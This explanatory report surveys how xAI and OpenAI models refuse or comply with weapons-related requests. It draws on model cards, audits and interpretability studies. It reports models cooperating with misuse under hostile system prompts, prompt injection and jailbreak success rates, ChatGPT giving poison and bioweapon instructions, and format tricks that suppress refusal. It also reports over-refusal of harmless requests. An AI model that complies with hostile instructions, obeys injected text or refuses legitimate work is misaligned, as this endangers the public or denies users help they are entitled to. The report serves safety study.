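The agent tasks come from AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model will use software tools for clearly malicious jobs such as fraud or harassment. Grok 4.20 did much worse on these than its predecessors, though it scored zero on plain requests. IBM's experiments showed a similar contrast between requests that resembled the training data and those that did not. But Grok 4.1 also had trained refusals and did no worse than Grok 4, so the move to training can't fully explain Grok 4.20's results.

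### When the system prompt asks for misuse

The April card also contains an automated audit, and its results are far less reassuring than those of the refusal test. The auditing program expands handwritten scenarios into detailed situations that pressure Grok to misbehave, and xAI counts how often Grok cooperates with misuse. xAI reports the following violation rates for three models.

| Audit of cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 (%) | Grok 4.1 (%) | Grok 4.20 (%) |
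|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19 | 33 | 14 |
| Agent tasks | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| With the system prompt overridden | 16 | 20 | 32 |

Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in chat, but its rate was twice Grok 4's when the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI calls this a side effect of better instruction following, which extended to harmful system prompts.

The rest of the table supports this explanation. With the hostile system prompts, Grok 4's rate on agent tasks did not change, Grok 4.1's was slightly lower, and Grok 4.20's rose by 14 percentage points. If Grok 4.20 had simply become worse at recognising misuse, its other two rates should have risen sharply too.

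A simple model shows why obedience can cost more than it gains. Let $b$ be the share of harmful scenarios in which a model would cooperate if left to its own judgement, and let $o$ be the chance that it follows the system prompt regardless. Its violation rates under a protective prompt and under a hostile one are then

$$v_{\text{protective}} = (1-o)\,b, \qquad v_{\text{hostile}} = o + (1-o)\,b$$

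If $b$ is 18% and the hostile rate is 32%, $o$ is about 17%. With the same obedience, a protective prompt would lower the violation rate only from 18% to about 15%. When a model already refuses most harmful requests, an instruction to comply can raise the violation rate much more than an instruction to refuse can lower it. Real models respond to instructions in more complicated ways, so these numbers are only an illustration.

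Developers still want models to obey system prompts. xAI credited this obedience for the success of Grok 4's written policy. It also suggested that better instruction following may explain why Grok 4.20 lied less under pressure, in 27% of cases on a standard honesty test, compared with 43% for Grok 4. In most of the system prompt experiments described earlier, compliance counted as a good result, which is reasonable when the person writing the prompt has good intentions.

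The 32% and 0% figures can both be right because they come from very different situations. In the ordinary refusal test, Grok receives one openly harmful message of a kind its training covered thoroughly. In the audit, it receives a detailed scenario designed to draw it into misuse, and the text it has learned to treat as authoritative supports that misuse.

Grok 4.20 also scored 0% when xAI put attacks in the system prompt of the refusal test, which is harder to explain. Those attacks were stock templates attached to single requests. xAI had trained the model against various attacks, and a template may be easy to recognise as an attack. A system prompt that describes a business and its supposed needs looks more like the instructions Grok is meant to follow.

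xAI doesn't say how many scenarios the audit used. With 100 for each model, the gap between Grok 4.1's 20% and Grok 4.20's 32% would be borderline statistically significant, though the gap between 16% and 32% would be more convincing. The company also doesn't say whether the hostile prompts replaced its own system prompt or were added to it. The scenarios cover misuse in general, so the 32% doesn't measure the share of weapons questions that Grok 4.20 would answer. Its input filters for chemistry and biology would still apply to some of those questions.

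A developer can in principle keep the benefits of obedience by training a model to rank the developer's policy above the customer's instructions, as xAI tried to do with Grok 4 Fast. Another result suggests that Grok 4.20 had not learned such a ranking well. AgentDojo, a public test, hides hostile instructions, which the model should not follow, in material it reads while using tools. These attacks succeeded in 2% of cases against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. However, Grok 4 was tested with a protective warning in place, so better training may not account for all of the difference.

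### Grok 4.5 and later

xAI had dropped the 1-in-20 threshold by the time it released its next major model. Under a new framework published on 30 June 2026, xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable from test results, safety margins and an overall judgement, with no maximum answer rate (xAI, 2026). Under the revised refusal policy, models should decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", whereas the earlier frameworks mentioned only criminal activity. Read literally, the new wording would cover a great deal of ordinary laboratory work, so it may be loose drafting.

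xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on its model card. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Training teaches the model to refuse clear harmful intent, while filters on some products look for biological and chemical weapons. System prompts now mainly encourage honesty and discourage needless refusals, but they still give special attention to CBRN weapons.

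xAI changed its tests along with the safeguards. The harmful requests now resemble ordinary consumer chats, and their intent ranges from clear to well hidden. This test is harder and more realistic than one made up of openly criminal requests, so the rise in the violation rate from 0% for Grok 4.20 to 1.1% for Grok 4.5 doesn't mean that refusals got worse. xAI also began to call this rate "compliance" and to report it in finer detail.

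The two summer cards give separate refusal rates for CBRN weapons. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous questions about biology, 96.7% about chemistry and 97.9% about radiological and nuclear subjects. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, reports 100% for biology and chemistry and the same 97.9% for radiological and nuclear subjects. Grok 4.6 also refused 90.7% of the most sensitive questions in a set of dual-use biology requests, up from 83.3%. xAI describes those questions as non-malicious but potentially useful for biological weapons work. By then, the company was counting refusals as successes even when the user had shown no bad intent, at least in the riskiest part of biology.

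Results under attack were less consistent. The violation rate on xAI's own collection of attacks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but on StrongREJECT, a public test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI keeps adding to its own collection and fixes the failures it finds, so a very low score there may partly reflect those fixes.

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology question in xAI's own test, but it refused a smaller share of dangerous tasks in an outside test in September. The biology software company LatchBio gave it ordinary research tasks and 46 others that hid a hazard, for instance in attached data or mislabelled files. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model tested scored above 50% on both. LatchBio attributes Grok's refusals mainly to the model's own reasoning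 and less to input classifiers.

In the same post, xAI says it considers the risk of refusing useful biological work as serious as the risk of aiding malicious use. If that means the two mistakes are equally bad on any given request, then by the formula in the first section, the model should refuse only when a request is more likely than not to be forbidden. xAI probably doesn't apply the principle so mechanically, given its high refusal rate on sensitive dual-use questions.

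Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with further safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports the company's claim that the model set records for blocking malicious requests on a LatchBio benchmark and on HackerBench, xAI's own cybersecurity test. The article gives no violation rates.

xAI did not repeat the April audit in the cards for Grok 4.5 or 4.6. Both models went first to programmers and businesses, through the programming interface and coding tools, and many of these customers write their own system prompts. The attacks on Grok 4.5 did include some in the system prompt, and Grok 4.6 faced longer attacks, with a violation rate of 1.0%. But Grok 4.20 had also scored close to zero against stock attacks in the system prompt, on the same card that reported the 32%.

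## ChatGPT and questions about biology

xAI trained Grok 4.20 to reason about a written refusal policy. OpenAI had published a similar method in December 2024 and used it for some of the models in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In August 2025 it announced a further change. The main reward in training would now depend on how dangerous and how useful the model's answer was, and no longer on whether the model had correctly chosen to refuse. OpenAI had subjects like biology in mind, where many of the riskiest questions are dual-use.

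### Deliberative alignment

In ordinary refusal training, a developer uses its policy to choose example answers, and the model has to infer the rules from those examples because it never sees the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason that models answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. Another reason it gives is that a model that answers immediately can't think through a borderline case. The method addresses both problems by teaching a reasoning model the text of the policy and training it to consult that text before it answers.

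Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI sorts a collection of requests by subject and puts the relevant part of its policy into the system prompt for each. The model then writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the policy text, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the two steps are

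$$(z,y)\sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid s,x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)$$

The model writes the examples with the policy in its context, then trains on them without it, so it must learn the policy's contents to reproduce the reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, using a scoring model that is given the policy. People write the policy, but they don't have to write example answers.

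In effect, the method trains a system prompt's instructions into the model, as xAI later did with Grok. Because the model has memorised the policy, it doesn't need a long prompt that competes with other instructions, but changing the policy requires more training.

OpenAI tested the method on o1, its first reasoning model. In one published example, a user disguised a request for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, the model identified the disguise and worked through the policy, then refused. OpenAI also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests, StrongREJECT for resistance to attacks and XSTest for false refusals. It reported that o1 had a better combination of results than the other models. All four models are now old, but OpenAI built its next method on the one tested here.

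### Safe completions

A model can know the policy well and still base its decision on the wrong thing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, a later model that OpenAI had also trained with deliberative alignment. Both asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model refused the one that sounded more suspicious and answered the other in full. It had learned to judge what the user seemed to want, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

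Like the earlier method, safe-completion training uses the written policy, but it gives the model three options. The model can answer directly, give a general answer that leaves out the restricted part, or decline with a short reason and safer suggestions.

Suppose a food science student asks how botulism gets into badly canned vegetables and how a laboratory confirms it. A hard refusal would be a single sentence declining to help with toxins, with no useful information, not even advice to throw the jar away. A full answer would explain the cause and prevention, then describe the laboratory work in as much detail as the model could supply, possibly including how to grow the bacterium. A safe completion would explain that spores survive poor canning, that proper heat and acidity prevent the problem, and that specialist laboratories can test for the toxin. It would leave out the laboratory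 procedure and refer the student to a food safety authority.

Reinforcement learning then teaches the model which option to prefer. One scoring model rates the answer's safety, $s$, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering alternatives. The invented scores below show how answers to the botulism question might be rated.

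| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safe completion | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The safe completion wins by a wide margin. But if the scoring model rated the full answer 1.0 for safety despite its laboratory details, the full answer would win. The method therefore shifts the hard judgement from the user's intentions to the content of the answer, which still requires knowing which details would help a person make a weapon.

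The formula also gives a completely useless refusal a score of zero, the same as a dangerous answer, so the training depends on giving credit for refusals that explain themselves. It can also reward a mild violation. In the example, a full answer with a safety score of 0.9 would score higher than the safe completion, because the extra help would outweigh the small penalty. A model trained this way might therefore make some additional minor mistakes while avoiding severe ones.

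OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the request seeks instructions for a crime. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable instructions. But if a user openly says they want to hurt people, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

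### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair resembled o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and differed from each other only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer each prompt four times. Another model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded the answers.

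In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for the other two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The graders also rated the safe answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The matched pair's ratings differed most on malicious prompts, where the new training raised the average by more than a point. Much of that gain could come from more informative refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with some safety education scores 2.

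The new training did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, the category that includes biological weapons. The researchers think the additional failures were probably minor, as one would expect from the reward formula.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The matched models were about equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3 on the same prompts, but the matched models' results suggest that much of this gain may have come from improvements other than safe-completion training.

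Safe completions may reduce the severity of failures more than their number. Among unsafe answers about biology, a grading model judged the potential harm to be moderate or high for 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. GPT-5 Thinking still sometimes gave out seriously hazardous information, as 3.7% of its unsafe answers received the most harmful grade.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

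| Model | Answers rated safe (%) | Answer judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model with refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Matched model with safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

Reviewers rated each answer on a four-point scale, with "clearly unsafe" as the lowest rating. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the matched pair and was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record in general knowledge work and did not show them its policy. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to how the public would see these answers, but people without laboratory training could easily miss the one detail that makes a biology answer dangerous.

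Some researchers favor more constructive answers but don't want to give up refusals. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the same boundary between answering and refusing, and tries to add explanations and safer alternatives to the refusals.

### What ChatGPT users asked in 2025

In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI warned that its next generation of models could help even people with no scientific background create biological weapons. Its executives expected some of those models to reach the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The next level, Critical, is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering work without human intervention.

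In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking the same rating. It described this as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added safeguards because of the rating, and it gave all the GPT-5 models safe-completion training.

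*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT that summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and, according to the Journal's sources, judged some of them "deadly accurate". The chatbot had given its instructions patiently and at a high school level. Pearl takes these to have been real users and not testers, though the Journal doesn't fully explain how anyone detected them.

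OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. US law did not require it to, as CybersecAsia notes in *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it finds a credible, real-world danger. It also said it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

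The published summaries of the report don't identify the model behind each answer. Anyone who asked before August 2025 was using a model from before GPT-5, without safe-completion training. Even after that, the extra safeguards may not have covered every conversation, because OpenAI did not treat any of its faster "Instant" models as High in biology until GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026. The only protections on the faster models in 2025 might therefore have been their training and whatever general monitoring OpenAI had in place. So the report shows that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but not how much of the failure was due to safe completions.

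The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds some of the Journal's reporting on decisions inside OpenAI. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5 came out, yet the company reportedly lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because the executives did not want to block health researchers. That aim is reasonable, but it makes a model more likely to answer in uncertain cases.

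The word "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many such questions ChatGPT refused. If it received 20,000 forbidden questions about biology over the summer and refused 98% of them, it would have given 400 forbidden answers. The real numbers could be better or worse. The figure covers people who asked, only some of whom are known to have received dangerous instructions, and it leaves out anyone OpenAI never noticed.

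It is also unclear how much the answers would have helped. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. Most of the questions were about poisons rather than biological weapons, but this is only partly reassuring because poisons generally take less skill to make.

The bans show that OpenAI's monitoring caught at least some of these users, but some of them had received answers before OpenAI closed their accounts.

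### Ratings and refusal results in 2026

OpenAI's more recent models are all more capable in biology. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) rates the three models in that family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High for biological and chemical risk. This was the first time OpenAI had given that rating to the smaller models in a family. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22.1%. The family passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level and on none of the three for Critical. In August, OpenAI gave updated ChatGPT versions of Sol and Luna the same rating and safeguards.

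The GPT-6 family followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Sol passed only two of the four thresholds for that level, so OpenAI evidently doesn't require a model to pass all four to receive the rating. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the three, scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for models that cross the Critical thresholds.

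Both cards include a test of how the models handle biology requests, using prompts from real conversations, attempts to break the safeguards, and synthetic data. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates. An answer counts as unsafe only if it breaks the policy, so a safe completion that follows the policy passes. The figures are for the models alone, without classifiers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests (%) | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests (%) | False refusals, benign requests (%) |
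|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9 | 4.5 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Astra's card repeats the earlier figures for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol exactly, so OpenAI seems to have used the same test for both families.

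GPT-5.4 Thinking gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it refused nearly a third of harmless requests. OpenAI then reduced false refusals to about 1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, but with what it calls a slight safety regression. Astra largely avoided this trade-off, giving unsafe answers to about 1 in 500 severe requests while refusing only 2.2% of harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth used a signal detection measure, $d'$, which helps to distinguish better judgement from greater caution. If an unsafe answer to a severe request counts as a missed refusal, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking both have a $d'$ of about 2.3. GPT-5.4 Thinking was more cautious than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but no better at telling severe requests from harmless ones. $d'$ then rises to 3.1 for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.9 for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had better judgement than GPT-5.5 Thinking,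 but OpenAI used all of the improvement to reduce false refusals, and reduced them so far that unsafe answers to severe requests became slightly more common.

These values are approximate because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, and small changes in a near-perfect score change $d'$ a lot. If Astra had handled 99.0% of severe requests safely instead of 99.8%, its $d'$ would be 4.3.

Astra's advantage is much larger under attack. OpenAI collected biology requests that other programs had written to get past earlier models' refusals. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, these attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the set of high-risk requests and 90% on the set of severe requests. Against Astra, the rates were 3% and 2%. The cheaper GPT-6 models had higher rates than Astra, at 14% and 19% for GPT-6 Sol and 26% and 27% for GPT-6 Luna.

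GPT-5.6 Sol scored very badly, but OpenAI designed the attacks to defeat models of that generation and ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product. Astra's score may overstate how well it resists attacks, since its training included attacks of this general kind. But half the test attacks came from an attacking program that had supplied none of the training data, so Astra had not simply memorised them.

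OpenAI publishes less about conventional weapons. The closest category in its GPT-5.6 tests is "violent illicit behaviour", which covers help with violence in general. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers in 6.6% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations, up from 2.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The GPT-5.6 card has no separate result for weapons design, so it doesn't show how the models would handle a question about missile guidance.

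An outside test produced much lower scores in biology. SecureBio, which helped xAI choose its filter topics, has a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts called BioTIER. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Astra later refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the benign ones.

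Part of the gap arises because the tests define success differently. OpenAI's test counts a general answer as safe if it omits the hazardous part. SecureBio's counts a response as a success only if a safeguard blocks the request or the reply doesn't substantively answer it. A safe completion can therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. According to OpenAI, SecureBio has noted that the answers it counts as failures vary in risk. The two organisations also used different prompts. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind the best models on the same scale, and SecureBio found that without the outer filters, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

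OpenAI is less worried about a single bad answer than about a long series of them. It assumes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps, so it combines refusals, blocks and bans to make getting that help slow and difficult. This assumption is plausible for biological weapons but applies less well to simple poisons, where one accurate answer might be enough.

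Astra also has a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model then withholds details on a wider range of dual-use subjects, and 97.7% of its answers met the stricter standard in OpenAI's test. Vetted research organisations can apply for looser limits.

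## Why a model refuses one form of a question and answers another

Whether a model refuses can depend on the form of a question as well as its subject. Small open-weight models offer the best evidence because researchers can both count their refusals and examine their internal signals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two such models the same weapons-related questions with and without a list of possible answers. The models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

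### The same questions in two forms

The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 expert-written questions used to estimate a model's hazardous knowledge. Of these, 1,273 are on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, one of them correct. Evaluators often treat a high score as a sign that a model is dangerous.

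To make an open version, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded 830 questions that made no sense without them. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each. In the multiple-choice version, they took the most probable reply and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. Because a model may refuse an open question once and answer it the next time, they collected ten replies per open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

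Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open replies (10.1%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%), so both models answered most of the questions in either form. Llama refused some questions in at least six of ten open tries. There were at most 618 of these, since 619 would have required 3,714 refusals. In multiple choice, Llama refused almost none of them and chose the right answer about as often as it did on questions it never refused, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its refusals.

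### Inside the two models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the tuned lens estimates at each layer which word the model will produce next. Epifantsev and colleagues used it to track the probabilities of the correct multiple-choice letter and of the word "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals but 1.7% of its other answers. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout in multiple choice, but in the open-ended version it rose gradually, from about layer 11 in Llama.

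The researchers also measured the similarity between Llama's internal signals and its "refusal direction", the average difference between its signals for requests it refuses and requests it answers. A similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
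| The same questions, in open form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Openly harmful requests | about 0.34 |

By this measure, the multiple-choice questions were nearly indistinguishable from harmless requests. Even in open form, questions that Llama usually refused were only about a quarter of the way from harmless to openly harmful. The researchers derived the direction from general harmful requests, so it may fit technical questions poorly. Alternatively, specialist questions may trigger refusal only weakly. Qwen's results showed a similar pattern but were too weak to support a conclusion.

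To test whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing the letter in Llama. (Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another.) The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal word's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore competes with refusing in Llama, but reducing this competition restored only a little refusal. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

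Llama refused less often in multiple choice mostly because of the required form of the reply rather than the list of options. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but got right in multiple choice, the refusal word still had a probability of about 0.5 when the options appeared without an instruction on how to reply. Adding the usual exam instruction to give only a letter lowered that probability to about 0.05.

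### Safety training covers fewer situations

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed an early explanation of uneven refusal, called mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more subjects and formats than its safety training, so the model can be competent in situations where developers have not trained it to refuse. The paper also described a conflict between objectives, since developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse.

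Wang, Teng and colleagues tested this explanation on 14 models in *Fake Alignment* (2024). When the models answered open questions about subjects such as privacy and legality, 85% to 100% of their answers were safe. Many did much worse when they had to choose the safer of two written answers. Baichuan2-13B, for example, fell from 100% to 45%. The models could handle multiple choice in general, since they averaged 76% on ordinary science questions in that format and 82% in open form. However, the safety test may have been stricter, because a model had to choose correctly even after the options were swapped, and the paper doesn't mention this rule for the science questions. *SG-Bench* (2024) likewise attributed such failures to safety training that focuses on written answers and pays little attention to tasks that require a judgement or a choice.

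*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the safety training of models that can either answer questions about an image or locate things in it. Training on question answering alone barely changed how often the models refused harmful location tasks. Training on location tasks alone increased refusals on both kinds of task, but the model then refused 55% of the harmless questions in one test. Safety training on one form of task can therefore increase refusals on another, but the reverse may not hold, and the model may also refuse harmless requests.

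Limited coverage could explain the WMDP result if Llama's refusal training contained few cases that called for a one-letter reply. This is an inference, because Epifantsev and colleagues didn't examine the training data. But their test of the instruction rules out the exam layout as the cause, since Llama could still refuse when it saw a list of options.

If this explanation is right, models should also answer harmful questions more often when the subject was rare in refusal training. The most direct evidence comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which took versions of three small models with no working safety training and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The models then gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% of those in other categories.

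That gap remains when vague categories are excluded, though they might account for some of it. People disagree about what counts as harmful in categories such as unqualified professional advice. Excluding professional advice, political campaigning and requests that were not clearly harmful gives rates of about 27% and 14%, calculated from the category results in the paper.

A category's share of the training data didn't always predict its harmful answer rate. Fraud made up 2.5% of the data and had a rate of 36.2%, while child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% and had a rate of zero. A model may need few examples to refuse requests involving child sexual abuse because nearly everything written about it condemns it. It may need more for questions about missile guidance or growing viruses, since many of them read like ordinary textbook exercises.

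Kumar and colleagues reduced the rate for rare categories from 29.7% to 7.5% by ordering the training from easy examples to hard ones and updating the comparison model between stages. Developers can therefore improve refusal in rare categories without collecting more examples. The original percentages overstate the risk from finished models. When the researchers applied the standard training to models that still had their original safeguards, harmful answers stayed below 1% on two tests and were 5% to 7% on the third. None of their categories covered only weapons.

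Training a model to refuse requests on one topic sometimes makes it refuse requests on many others. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal training on harmful political requests alone cut unsafe answers on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%, but false refusals rose from 2% to 74% on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. That model would probably refuse many weapons questions it had never trained on, and many legitimate questions from chemists. Adding borderline but harmless requests to the training data reduced false refusals on similar requests from 33% to 4%, but correct refusals also fell from 92% to 88%.

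### The first words of an answer

Safety training may also affect too little of each answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure how far the training reached beyond such openings, they compared the chat model with the base model from which its developer had made it. Let $x$ be a request and $y$ a harmful answer. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated

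$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make the same predictions for the next fragment, and it grows as they diverge. It was much larger at the first few positions than later in the answer.

The first words of an answer can have a large effect even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then provide what someone asked for.

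Training does little to teach a model more than this. People seldom write examples in which an assistant begins to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the later text that would need correcting. Two later papers offer mathematical explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early fragments get a stronger training signal because all later ones depend on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

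This explanation fits the effect of the letter instruction best of the three. Llama's refusals nearly always began with "I", and a reply that must be one letter from A to D can't begin that way. But the explanation doesn't account for why Llama refused some open questions and answered many others in the same field.

A model with this weakness should tend to fail completely on subjects that were rare in refusal training, because if the unfamiliar question doesn't prompt a refusal at the start, little in the later training would stop the answer halfway. Newer results suggest that developers can change this. Kumar and colleagues' staged training made the models suppress unsafe text nearly three times as strongly, even 20 to 100 fragments into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm grows as a harmful answer gets longer, but is clear only at certain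 positions, such as the markers that introduce the assistant's turn.

This explanation also needs adjusting for reasoning models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to reply. Its safety training had an effect throughout the assessment, and the effect was strongest near the decision. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some poorly aligned reasoning models recognised a harmful request while reasoning, but their refusal signal dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Epifantsev and colleagues ran their models without reasoning, so a reasoning model might respond differently to the same multiple-choice questions.

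### Recognising harm without refusing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction used in the WMDP study. Strengthening the signal along that direction made models refuse harmless requests. A 2025 paper showed that this signal differs from a model's representation of whether a request is harmful, although researchers had often used the signal as a measure of it.

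In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the end of the user's text and a refusal signal slightly later, at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the directions of the two signals had a similarity of only about 0.1. To test whether the signals did different things, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer to yes, but strengthening the refusal signal did not. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or answer one that it represents as harmful.

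In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found two separate signals in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signals were closely aligned in the middle layers but diverged in the late ones. Models also detected harm in their own answers while generating them, even when they had not detected it in the request.

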